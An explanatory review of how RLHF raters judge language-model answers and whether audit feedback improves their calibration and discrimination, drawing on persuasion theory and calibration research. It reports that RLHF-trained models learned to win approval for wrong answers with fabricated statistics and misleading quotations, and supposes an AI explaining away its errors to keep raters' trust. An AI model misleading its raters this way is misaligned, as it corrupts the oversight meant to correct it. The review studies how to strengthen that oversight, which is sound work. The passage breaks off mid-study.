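# Ground-truth outcome feedback and trust recalibration in human raters

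## What raters approve and what an audit tells them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method of training language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. People called raters read a model's answers and judge them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use raters' judgments to evaluate finished models.

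Some of raters' mistakes come from the support that accompanies an answer. A rater may approve a wrong answer because it includes a convincing quotation, when they would have rejected it without one. A developer who later discovers the error can tell the rater about it. The rater may then learn to recognise the kind of support that misled them, or they may become more suspicious of every answer, including good ones.

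### One rating episode

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a rating task with the usual steps. Raters saw a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), two possible answers, and the model's chosen answer with an argument for it. They had three minutes, too little time to read the whole passage carefully. They then rated their confidence that the model was right on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. When rating computer programs, they had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

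One question in the study was whether redirecting funds towards open-access journals would improve the publications overall or increase publishers' funds. The model chose the second answer, which was wrong, and supported it with what looked like extracts from the passage, including named researchers and a gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. Wen and colleagues classify the statistics as fabricated. The rater agreed with the model and gave the statistics as a reason. Even genuine figures of this kind would have been weak support, since a gain to a national economy is different from a gain to publishers.

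Raters who check facts work at a similar pace. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people recruited online judged whether single sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models were accurate, and they could search the web. They completed about 25 ratings an hour, or one every two and a half minutes. Individual ratings matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several raters raised this to 80.6%.

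Wen and colleagues distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a rater approves it, and how the reward model scores it. Training uses only the score. If raters approve answers more readily when they contain quotations and figures, a reward model fitted to their judgments will score such answers highly, and training will favour them whether they are right or wrong. In Wen and colleagues' study, the reward signals came from other sources, mainly other people's earlier judgments. The timed raters evaluated the answers, and they approved more of the wrong ones after the model was trained. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that many protocols for collecting judgments don't specify the criteria, so the reward model learns whatever happened to influence the raters.

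### Why evidence can win approval for a wrong answer

Evidence helps a rater to the extent that it appears more often with correct answers than with wrong ones. A language model can produce a quotation, a citation or a chain of reasoning for either. If nine in ten of its correct answers and nine in ten of its wrong ones include a quotation, the presence of a quotation doesn't help a rater tell them apart. The quotation's content might, but the rater would have to check the source, and the task may not allow time for that. From here on, "persuasive evidence" means support that raises the chance of approval whether or not the answer is correct.

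Citations are the best-documented case. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models with web search and choose the better response. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it, then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning the vote. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Users apparently rewarded the presence of a citation and seldom considered whether it supported the claim. The analysis is correlational, though, and responses with many citations may have had other merits that users noticed. The votes also record preference, which is a looser standard than correctness.

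Other raters judge citations better than those in Search Arena. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, though five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with valid ones. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers who had access to the cited sources. These raters slightly preferred responses that drew on more varied sources, and when variety was equal, they preferred fewer citations. In a second set of only 169 comparisons, a one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list was associated with a drop of 10 percentage points in a response's chance of winning. Expertise and access to sources probably both contribute to the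 difference from Search Arena, but these data cannot separate their effects.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations also made people more confident that a model's answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants saw the model's answer with a long explanation, a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

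Evidence can still help raters. Jain and colleagues gave some raters help from an AI fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. The quotations were verbatim extracts from web pages, and the display identified them as such. In the open-access example, the rater had no such assurance. A rule such as "distrust quotations" would therefore prevent the error in that example but discard useful information in the fact-checking task.

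### Audits, feedback and two kinds of skill

Ground truth is the correct answer as established by a check more reliable than the rater's judgment. Wen and colleagues checked answers to reading questions against the combined verdict of three to five people who had no time limit, and they checked programs with a set of tests, 34 on average. An audit applies such a check to an answer that a rater has already judged. Audits cost far more than ratings, so developers can audit only a fraction of answers. A false approval is a rater's approval of an answer that an audit shows to be wrong.

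Outcome feedback means telling a person the correct answer after they make a judgment. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants this feedback after each conversation with an AI adviser in the first experiment, but not in the second. If an audit's result stays in the developer's database, the developer can still correct the label, but the rater gets no feedback and will judge the next answer as before.

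Calibration, one of two skills that feedback could improve, is the match between a rater's stated confidence and how often the rater is right. When a well-calibrated rater makes judgments with 75% confidence, three quarters of them are correct. Steyvers and colleagues measure calibration by sorting judgments into bands of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, with more weight on bands that contain more judgments. A perfectly calibrated rater scores zero. People who check claims with AI help tend to fall short of this. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that participants who had supporting evidence or explanations gave their wrong judgments an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

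Discrimination is the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, reached about 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had a usable signal of doubt that their explanations did not convey.

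A rater can become better calibrated without getting better at spotting wrong answers. Suppose a rater is 95% sure of every answer they approve, but only 86% of those answers are correct. After feedback, they state 86% every time. Their calibration on approvals is now almost perfect, but they still can't tell which approvals are wrong. This is a blanket discount, where the rater trusts all answers from a source less without distinguishing good ones from bad.

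### A worked example

Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct and 200 wrong. A rater approves 720 of the correct answers and 120 of the wrong ones. Of the 840 approvals, 14.3% are false. The rater judges 800 answers correctly (720 correct approvals and 80 correct rejections), or 80%.

After hearing that many of the approvals were wrong, the rater could reject a random half of the answers they would have approved. If they have noticed a feature that appears in 90 of the 120 wrong approvals but only 40 of the 720 correct ones, they could instead reject every answer that has it. The feature might be a quotation that stops just before the sentence that would contradict the answer.

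| Rater | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | False share of approvals | Judgments that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 720 | 120 | 14.3% | 80% |
| Rejects half of approvals at random | 360 | 60 | 14.3% | 50% |
| Rejects answers with the feature | 680 | 30 | 4.2% | 85% |

Random rejection halves the number of false approvals, but each approval is as likely to be false as before, and the rater now rejects 440 correct answers instead of 80. Their judgments have become much worse training data, though counting only false approvals would suggest an improvement. The rater who uses the feature gives up 40 correct answers and avoids approving 90 wrong ones.

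The gain depends entirely on how unevenly the feature is spread between correct and wrong approvals. Had it appeared in three quarters of each, the same policy would have left 180 correct and 30 wrong answers approved. The false share would again have been 14.3%, and accuracy would have fallen to 35%. If quotations are equally common in right and wrong answers, a rater who has learned to distrust them believes they have found a warning sign but is only approving fewer answers of both kinds, in the same proportion.

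Real raters seldom reject at random. A more natural reaction is to require an answer to seem more convincing than before. Signal detection theory, a model of decision-making from psychology, treats the rater's impressions of correct and of wrong answers as two overlapping bell curves, here of equal width. The rater approves everything above a cut-off. Discrimination is the distance between the curves, and a blanket discount moves only the cut-off. Before feedback, the rater approves 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, which puts the curves about one standard deviation apart. In this model, if the cut-off rises until only 60 wrong answers pass, about 554 correct ones pass with them. An auditor who looked only at approvals would see an improvement, because the false share falls to 9.8%. But accuracy drops to 69%, and the rater can tell right from wrong no better than before.

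The example also shows why two error rates need separate names. The false share of approvals is the number of false approvals divided by all approvals (120 out of 840). The false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues report, is the number of false approvals divided by all wrong answers (120 out of 200, or 60%), and raising the bar for approval always lowers it.

### Three outcomes to keep apart

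Feedback could lower a rater's overall trust, improve their discrimination, or produce learning that lasts after the feedback stops. These effects may occur together, and a study that measures only one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

Lower trust is the easiest change to detect and the easiest to misread. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) reviews research on training people to spot false news, where many studies ask for ratings of reliability on a seven-point scale. If ratings of false items fall, people may have become better at spotting them, or they may be giving lower ratings in general. Adding true items and comparing the two averages does not fully solve the problem. Higham and colleagues modelled people with a fixed ability to tell true from false who used the scale in three different ways.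 The gap between the average ratings was 1.00, 1.18 and 2.18, while the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a measure of discrimination, hardly changed. A study of raters therefore needs correct answers as well as wrong ones, and a measure of discrimination that does not shift with the rater's general strictness.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the first two countries, most of the interventions lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports a similar pattern for an online game meant to build resistance to false news. Players became more inclined to call items false, but got little if any better at telling true items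 from false ones. However, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that such games and videos improved this ability without making people more sceptical in general. The pooled analysis is far larger and uses the appropriate measure, so general suspicion is a risk of such training but not a certain result. It is also indirect evidence about raters, because a game or video teaches a general lesson about manipulation, whereas an audit corrects a particular judgment the rater has made.

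To show that learning lasts, a study has to test raters again some time after feedback ends. The test has to use new answers, some with the misleading feature and some with sound support that resembles it. When Hoes and colleagues questioned their American participants again one week later, all the effects had disappeared, including both the benefit and the scepticism. Similarly, a rater might reach 85% accuracy while receiving audit results and fall back to 80% a month after they stop. The audits would still have improved the labels collected in the meantime, but the developer would have to keep paying for them to maintain the improvement.

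## Theory: what a rater could learn from audited approvals

Even a rater who remembered every audit result and weighed it correctly would learn slowly, because audits are rare and may cover only some judgments. Ordinary statistics gives the rate of learning when the source never changes. Economists have also studied sources that adapt to their audience, and learners who start with a mistaken idea of how a source works.

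### An ideal learner

Suppose a rater wants to know what share of their approvals are false. Before any audit they have a rough idea, which a statistician could describe with a Beta distribution, a curve over all the values from 0 to 1 that the share might take. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape. They act like the results of imaginary earlier audits, with a false approvals and b correct ones, and the rater's best estimate is a/(a + b). If auditors then check n randomly chosen approvals and find k of them false, Bayes' rule turns Beta(a, b) into

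Beta(a + k, b + n − k),

and the best estimate becomes (a + k)/(a + b + n).

A rater who starts from Beta(1, 9) expects 10% of their approvals to be false and is about as confident in that estimate as ten audits would justify. One false approval raises the estimate to 2/11, or 18%. It then takes nine correct approvals in a row to bring it back to 10%. If 20 audits in total reveal five false approvals, the rater's distribution becomes Beta(6, 24), with an estimate of 20%. The true share then has a 95% probability of lying between 8% and 36%, so the original 10% is still plausible.

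This learner tracks one overall rate, which can improve calibration but not discrimination. To discriminate, the rater needs separate counts for approvals with and without some feature. In the 1,000-answer example, the two estimates would converge on 69% for approvals with the misleading kind of quotation and 4% for the rest. The number of counts grows quickly as features are added, though. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, and most combinations would never turn up in an audit.

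### How many audits it takes

The following figures are illustrative calculations. A rater wants to find out whether 20% of their approvals are false or only 10%. They accept a 5% risk of raising the alarm when the true share is 10%, and they want an 80% chance of noticing when it is 20%. The usual approximation for the number of audits is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 69,

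where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 78. About 70 audited approvals is therefore a fair round figure, if slightly optimistic.

If auditors check 2% of approvals, the rater must approve about 3,500 answers to receive 70 results. If the lesson concerns a feature that only one approval in ten has, the figure is 35,000. (The rater would also have to estimate the false share among ordinary approvals, but those are so much more common that this raises the requirement only from about 70 audits to about 80.)

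| What the rater has to find out | Audits needed | Approvals needed at a 2% audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether 20% or 10% of all approvals are false | 70 | 3,500 |
| The same, for approvals with a feature that one in ten has | 70 with the feature | 35,000 |
| Whether 69% or 14% of approvals with the quotation are false | 5 with the feature | 1,600 |

Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers made 25 ratings an hour. At that pace, a rater who approves 84% of answers would need about 170 hours to make 3,500 approvals and about 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to make 35,000.

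The last row is more encouraging because the quotation in the 1,000-answer example is such a strong warning sign that three false approvals among five audited ones would meet the same statistical standard. But this calculation assumes the rater already suspects that feature. A rater who tests twenty harmless features, each with the same 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect one to look dangerous by chance.

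Pooling helps with both problems. If the same feature misleads 100 raters, each needs to approve only 350 answers for the group to reach 35,000, and a developer can analyse the combined results and tell the raters what it finds. A rater who sees only their own audits could learn about obvious defects, but would probably never get enough results to learn about subtle ones.

### What one-sided feedback hides

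In these calculations, the rater sees every audit result, but a developer might report only the false approvals, since those are the labels that need correcting. Suppose auditors check all 840 approvals in the 1,000-answer example and tell the rater about the 120 false ones. The rater notices that 90 of them contain a quotation that stops too early.

Whether this is a useful warning sign depends on how many of the 720 correct approvals also have the feature, and the rater gets no reports on correct approvals. If 40 of them have it, 90 of the 130 approvals with the feature are false, or 69%. If 400 have it, 90 of 490 are false, or 18%, little more than the 14% for all approvals. The rater receives the same 120 reports in both cases. Rejecting every answer with the feature would raise accuracy in the first case but cut it from 80% to 49% in the second.

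Before the rater looks at the quotation, the odds that an approval is false are 1 to 6. Under Bayes' rule, the feature multiplies those odds by its frequency among false approvals divided by its frequency among correct ones. That is 75% divided by 5.6% (a factor of 13.5) if 40 correct approvals have the feature, and 75% divided by 55.6% (a factor of 1.35) if 400 do. Reports of false approvals supply the 75% but never the frequency among correct approvals, which the rater also needs to update the odds.

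One-sided feedback can also inflate general distrust. If the rater who started from Beta(1, 9) hears about the five false approvals but not the 15 correct ones, and updates only on what they hear, they reach Beta(6, 9) and an estimate of 40% instead of 20%. A careful rater could avoid this by treating silence as evidence that an approval was correct, but only if they know which approvals the auditors checked. When auditors check an unannounced 2% of approvals, silence about a particular approval lowers the chance that it is false only from 14.3% to 14.0%.

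Audits of approvals also can't reveal wrongful rejections, such as the 80 correct answers that the rater in the example rejected. A rater who decides to reject every answer with a quotation stops receiving audit results about quotations, and so can't learn from the audits if the rule is a bad one. To fix this, auditors would have to check a random sample of rejections too, and tell the rater about correct approvals as well as false ones.

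Selective records can mislead in the direction of trust as well. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a seller of refurbished phones whose public honesty score depends on what happens when a phone is bad. If the seller admits the defect, the score always goes up. If the seller hides it, the score goes down only when somebody detects the lie. For a seller who lies about a share u of bad phones, with a share γ of the lies detected, the score settles at

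(1 − u)/(1 − u + γu).

A seller who lies half the time and is caught in 30% of those lies gets a score of 77%. If only 2% of the lies were caught, matching the audit rate above, the score would be 98%. The closest parallel in rating is a model that sometimes flags its answers as uncertain. The rater sees every flag immediately but learns that a confident answer is false only if an auditor checks it.

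A buyer who knows the detection rate can work out the true rate of lying from the score. Arcaklioglu and Eksin compare such buyers with those who take the score at face value. When 30% of phones are good, the detection rate is 30% and buyers weigh the two kinds of mistake equally, the seller makes a sale in 42% of periods if buyers take the score at face value and in 30% if they correct for undetected lies. In the limit where the score changes slowly, the seller benefits from managing it only when buyers don't make this correction. Telling raters how often auditors check, and which judgments they check, could therefore matter as much as telling them the results.

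### Persuading someone who knows the odds

So far, the source has behaved the same way whatever the rater does. Economists call a party who supplies information a sender and the party who acts on it a receiver. They usually assume that the sender chooses evidence with the receiver's reaction in mind. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask how much a sender can influence a receiver who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the sender produces the evidence.

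In their example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. A judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor, who wants as many convictions as possible, chooses what investigation to run and must report the result truthfully. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so the judge convicts all 60 defendants, including the 30 who are innocent.

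Outcome feedback would not help this judge. She already expects half of her convictions to be wrong, so she is perfectly calibrated, and she is making the best use of the evidence she has. She gets 70 of 100 cases right, the same number as if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. Bayes' rule requires only that the prosecutor leave the judge with beliefs that average to her starting figure of 30% (here 60% of cases at 50% and 40% at zero).

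But a stricter standard would help the judge. If she could commit to convicting only when she is at least 75% confident, the prosecutor's best investigation would implicate the 30 guilty defendants and only 10 innocent ones, and she would get 90 cases right. She would have to stick to this rule even when guilt is 60% likely and convicting would be the better bet. A higher bar for every approval reduces the rater's correct answers when the source is fixed, as the signal-detection example showed, but it can lead to better evidence when the source is able to produce it and has a reason to.

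The result assumes that the prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and hides nothing afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where this is roughly true, such as medical journals that require researchers to register trials before they enrol patients. They also prove that the sender can never gain more without commitment than with it. There is no such commitment with a language model, but its way of producing answers is fixed between training runs, even if raters don't know the odds. Audits could reveal those odds, which would remain useful until the next training run.

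### When a record keeps a sender honest

Without commitment, a sender may still be truthful to protect future credibility. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Reliable behaviour builds a reputation, which a hostile adviser can eventually gain from exploiting. While a hostile adviser imitates a friendly one perfectly, each accurate answer is equally likely from both, so even a hundred successful audits don't change the probability that the adviser is hostile. Audits of easy or unimportant answers may therefore provide little evidence about the answers where the adviser would benefit from deception.

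In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) show how a public record of outcomes can replace commitment. A third of a seller's goods are high quality, and each new customer will buy only if the chance of high quality is at least a half. In a single encounter, the seller would recommend everything, so customers would ignore the recommendation. With repeated sales and public reviews, customers can respond to a bad review by ignoring the seller for a while. If reviews are accurate with probability p, this period must cost the seller the profit from 1/p sales. The expected cost of a lie is then p × 1/p = 1 sale, which cancels the gain.

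Inaccurate reviews lower the seller's profit, because honest sellers also get bad reviews. The seller's average profit per period is (2p − 1)/(3p) of a sale, where p is the probability that a review is right. This is 0.33 when reviews are always right, 0.30 when they are right 90% of the time and 0.11 when they are right 60% of the time. Any scheme that penalises a source for failed audits will also penalise honest sources if the auditors' ground truth is unreliable.

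Best and Quigley show that hiding detail from customers can reduce the waste. In their scheme, an aggregator collects many reviews and publishes only a rating of good or bad. The rating turns bad for a fixed period if the number of bad reviews reaches a limit, and customers don't know when the next test is due. A patient seller can then do almost as well as one who could commit to a recommendation policy. This seller would most like to commit to recommending all the good goods and half of the bad ones, a policy from which customers gain nothing on average. A working reputation system can therefore sustain trust in a source whose recommendations are often wrong.

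A case from finance suggests that even a crude record has some effect. In 2002 the US National Association of Securities Dealers made brokerages disclose the mix of their recommendations. Best and Quigley cite research in which "buy" advice then fell from 60% to 42% of the total and share prices responded more strongly to it. However, the disclosure did not cover whether the recommendations proved right. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) analyses this weakness in general, treating a sender's departure from a promised policy as undetectable if the overall mix of messages stays the same. A brokerage could keep "buy" at 42% and change which shares got the label. Likewise, a developer who tracked only how often a model sounded confident would miss a shift of confident wording from its correct answers to its wrong ones.

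Researchers disagree somewhat about whether senders should alternate between building trust and exploiting it. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, when the score changes slowly, such cycles earn no more than holding the score at the best single level, because the sender has to regain through honesty whatever credibility they lost by lying. Cycles earn more when switching between honesty and lying is costly, or when demand is seasonal. This is compatible with Sobel's account of cashing in, since Arcaklioglu and Eksin measure average sales over an endless relationship, where the profit from one final betrayal doesn't affect the average. For a rater, a single harmful betrayal might be the main concern.

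### Why a retrained model is a different case

Several assumptions behind these results fail when the sender is a language model trained on approvals. The seller tells the truth because lying could lose it later sales. In the usual form of RLHF, the reward depends on the current answer, so training does not reward a model for protecting its reputation with a rater. The developer may care about that reputation, but it is not part of the training signal unless the developer adds it.

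The seller also knows which goods are bad, whereas a language model may produce a false answer without any internal sign that it is false. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities are partly informative, so real systems fall somewhere between these two cases. A seller's record belongs to one continuing business, but a retrained model may keep its name and no longer behave as it did when it earned its record.

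Raters can still influence the model through their labels. If they learn to reject answers with truncated quotations, further training can make such answers rarer, but only after the developer fits a new reward model to the new labels, because the old one still rewards those answers. Once the new reward model is in use, training will favour whatever else wins approval, including misleading features that raters haven't yet learned to spot. Their knowledge of truncated quotations then becomes less useful, and they need new audits to learn to spot the next feature.

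An ideal learner would give old audits less weight when the source is changing, but this conflicts with the need for large samples. If each result loses 5% of its weight whenever a new one arrives, the total weight never exceeds that of 20 current audits. Twenty audits are enough to detect the flagrant quotation problem if most of them concern it, but far fewer than the 70 needed to tell 20% from 10%.

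### Learning with a wrong model of the source

The ideal learner also had the advantage of considering the truth among the possibilities. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, study people who lack this advantage. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each person acts in the way that is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are the closest fit to what they observe among the explanations they are willing to consider. The closest fit is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the actual ones. More data will not add the true explanation to those a person is willing to consider.

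A rater might assume that a model has one error rate for all its answers. If auditors check the rater's approvals at random and report every result, the best-fitting single rate is the average, 14.3%, and with enough audits the rater becomes almost certain of it. In fact, 69% of their approvals with the truncated quotation are false, compared with 4% of the others. Although the feedback is accurate, complete for approvals and unlimited in quantity, the rater learns only to discount every answer equally, because they haven't considered that errors might be associated with a particular kind of support.

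People's choices can also help sustain a wrong belief, because they affect what people observe. Suppose a rater assumes that the share of their approvals that turn out to be wrong is the model's error rate. In the signal-detection example, that share falls from 14.3% to 9.8% when the rater becomes stricter, although the model still gets 20% of its answers wrong. The rater concludes that the model has improved and may relax again. Their strictness and their belief can settle at levels that support each other. If the rater can tell right answers from wrong ones at all, the believed error rate will stay below the true 20%, because the rater has already filtered out some of the errors.

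*Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) extends the theory to people whose actions change the environment and who hold a simplified view of how it changes. Raters whose approvals go into the next version of a model are in this position. If they assume the model is fixed, they will average audit results across versions, and that average may not be accurate for any of them.

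A source may itself supply the wrong explanation. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) describes persuaders who add no new facts but propose a way of interpreting data the receiver already has. An AI system could attribute its last five errors to badly worded questions. If the rater finds that this explanation fits the record, they may keep trusting the quotations that misled them.

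These results favour feedback that includes an explanation. If an auditor reports only "this answer was wrong", the rater has to guess the cause from those they can already think of. Adding "the quotation stops before the sentence that contradicts the answer" gives the rater another possible cause to consider, though the auditor should first check how often such quotations accompany correct answers. The theory does not predict how readily people drop a wrong explanation when results count against it. *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) studies that question in the laboratory.

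## Calibration training: does outcome feedback correct confidence?

Psychologists have tried to train people's confidence since at least the 1950s. In a typical experiment, people answer questions, state how sure they are of each answer, and then find out how they did. The feedback usually arrives quickly, covers every judgment and comes from a reliable answer key, which makes the task easier than the one raters face. If people can't learn to adjust their confidence under these conditions, a few audits are unlikely to teach raters to adjust theirs.

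### The Brier score and its parts

Researchers often score confidence with the Brier score, which is the average of (f − d)² over all judgments, where f is the stated probability and d is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

A single score mixes calibration with discrimination. In 1973 Allan Murphy published a way to separate them in a meteorology journal:

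Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate the parts, researchers group judgments with the same or similar stated probabilities. Reliability is the squared gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened in each group, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. Despite its name, it measures calibration error, so zero is best. Resolution is the squared gap between how often the event happened in each group and how often it happened overall, averaged in the same way. It measures discrimination, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. If a share p of answers is correct, it equals p(1 − p).

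Suppose the rater in the 1,000-answer example gives every answer they approve a 95% chance of being correct and every answer they reject a 20% chance. In fact, 86% of the approved answers and 50% of the rejected ones are correct. Uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 throughout.

| Rater | Stated chance (approved / rejected) | Actually correct (approved / rejected) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
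|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 95% / 20% | 86% / 50% | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| Corrects the two percentages | 86% / 50% | 86% / 50% | 0 | 0.017 | 0.143 |
| Learns the misleading feature | 95% / 20% | 96% / 41% | 0.013 | 0.061 | 0.112 |

The second rater has eliminated their calibration error but learned nothing about which approvals are wrong. The third rater still states the wrong percentage for rejected answers but has more than tripled their resolution. A person who said 80% for all 1,000 answers would get a Brier score of 0.16, slightly better than the first rater's, but their judgments would be useless for choosing between answers. A better Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a rater has learned to recognise bad support.

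### Showing people their own record

Besides telling people the right answers, researchers have tried two other kinds of feedback. Performance feedback summarises people's record, for example by showing that only 70% of the answers they called certain were right. Environmental feedback gives them information about the subject, for example by telling a doctor that a high fever is associated with pneumonia.

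Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) ran one of the most intensive tests of performance feedback. Participants answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 training sessions. After every session, each participant spent five to ten minutes going over their results, including a graph of confidence against accuracy. Their calibration clearly improved but their discrimination did not. Most of the gain in calibration seems to have come from the first session.

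*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) reviews that experiment and compares performance and environmental feedback on the same task. Stone and Opel recruited 84 students who knew little about art history and showed them 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard and half easy. For each slide, the students stated the probability that the work came from the later of two periods. The performance feedback group then saw a graph of their own results and received a few minutes of individual advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. The environmental feedback group attended a half-hour lecture on the features of each period and practised on 20 slides, while a control group did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, in percentage points.

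| Training | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Resolution, hard slides | Resolution, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own record | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| Unrelated task | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Students who saw their own record became less overconfident, largely because they stopped using 0% and 100% and gave most of their answers between 30% and 70%. On hard slides, they improved more than the control group, but the difference was barely statistically significant. They became no better at telling the periods apart.

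The lecture improved discrimination, most clearly on hard slides, where accuracy rose from 57% to 71%. On easy slides, accuracy rose from 74% to 81%, but average confidence rose from about 78% to 92%. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecturer presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students thought they had learned more than they had. An auditor who explains how a misleading quotation works also gives environmental feedback. Raters may get better at spotting such quotations and still end up overconfident.

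A drop in confidence can also be mistaken for better calibration. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The course included about 200 practice questions with outcome and performance feedback. It also taught techniques such as the premortem, in which people assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why. In the tests, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about city populations. For 20 other cities, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained the population.

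Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges but underconfident about the true-or-false statements, of which they got 80% right. Afterwards they were less confident on both tasks, which reduced their overconfidence about the ranges but increased their underconfidence about the statements. Averaged over the two tasks, confidence exceeded accuracy by 21 percentage points before the course and by 1 point after it. The final average was small because overconfidence about the ranges and underconfidence about the statements, each more than 10 points, nearly cancelled out. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other.

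The study had no control group, so something other than the course might have contributed to the change. The course also covered overconfidence far more than underconfidence, and a more balanced one might have worked better. Even so, if Kelly and Mandel had tested only the ranges, they would have concluded that the course was highly effective. A developer who measures only false approvals could make the same mistake.

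Much longer practice in which people were scored on their confidence has produced a more encouraging result. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, had 61 people decide which of two images was brighter and rate their confidence. Each person completed 2,160 trials over eight sessions and received points after every 27 trials. One group earned points based on one minus the Brier score, which rewarded high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. The other group earned points for coping with harder images. Software adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone at about 75% correct, so changes in confidence couldn't simply reflect improvement at judging brightness.

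The group that earned points for well-placed confidence improved on the Brier measure, even on a memory task they hadn't been trained on. Part of the gain came from a general shift in confidence, but these participants also got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The students and analysts had shown no sign of this after performance feedback. The improvement required ground truth for every trial. If auditors checked only 2% of a rater's judgments, the rater would have to make 108,000 judgments to receive as many results as these participants did.

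### Right answers, one at a time

Raters usually learn from an audit only that an approved answer was wrong, without a score or a graph. Researchers disagree about whether a series of such results improves calibration. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, write that neither outcome feedback nor scoring rules improve it. They cite Baranski and Petrusic (1994), who studied confidence in perceptual judgments, and Martin and Mandel's *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence* (2025). A score gives people more information than the right answer does, so only the older study bears directly on plain outcome feedback.

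The main evidence on the other side comes from *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022). In the first experiment, people saw ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country, forecast the next year's figure, and stated the chance that their forecast was within 20% of the true value. One group learned the true value after each of the first ten countries, then forecast ten more without feedback. The other group received no feedback. Niu and Harvey analysed the results of 87 people.

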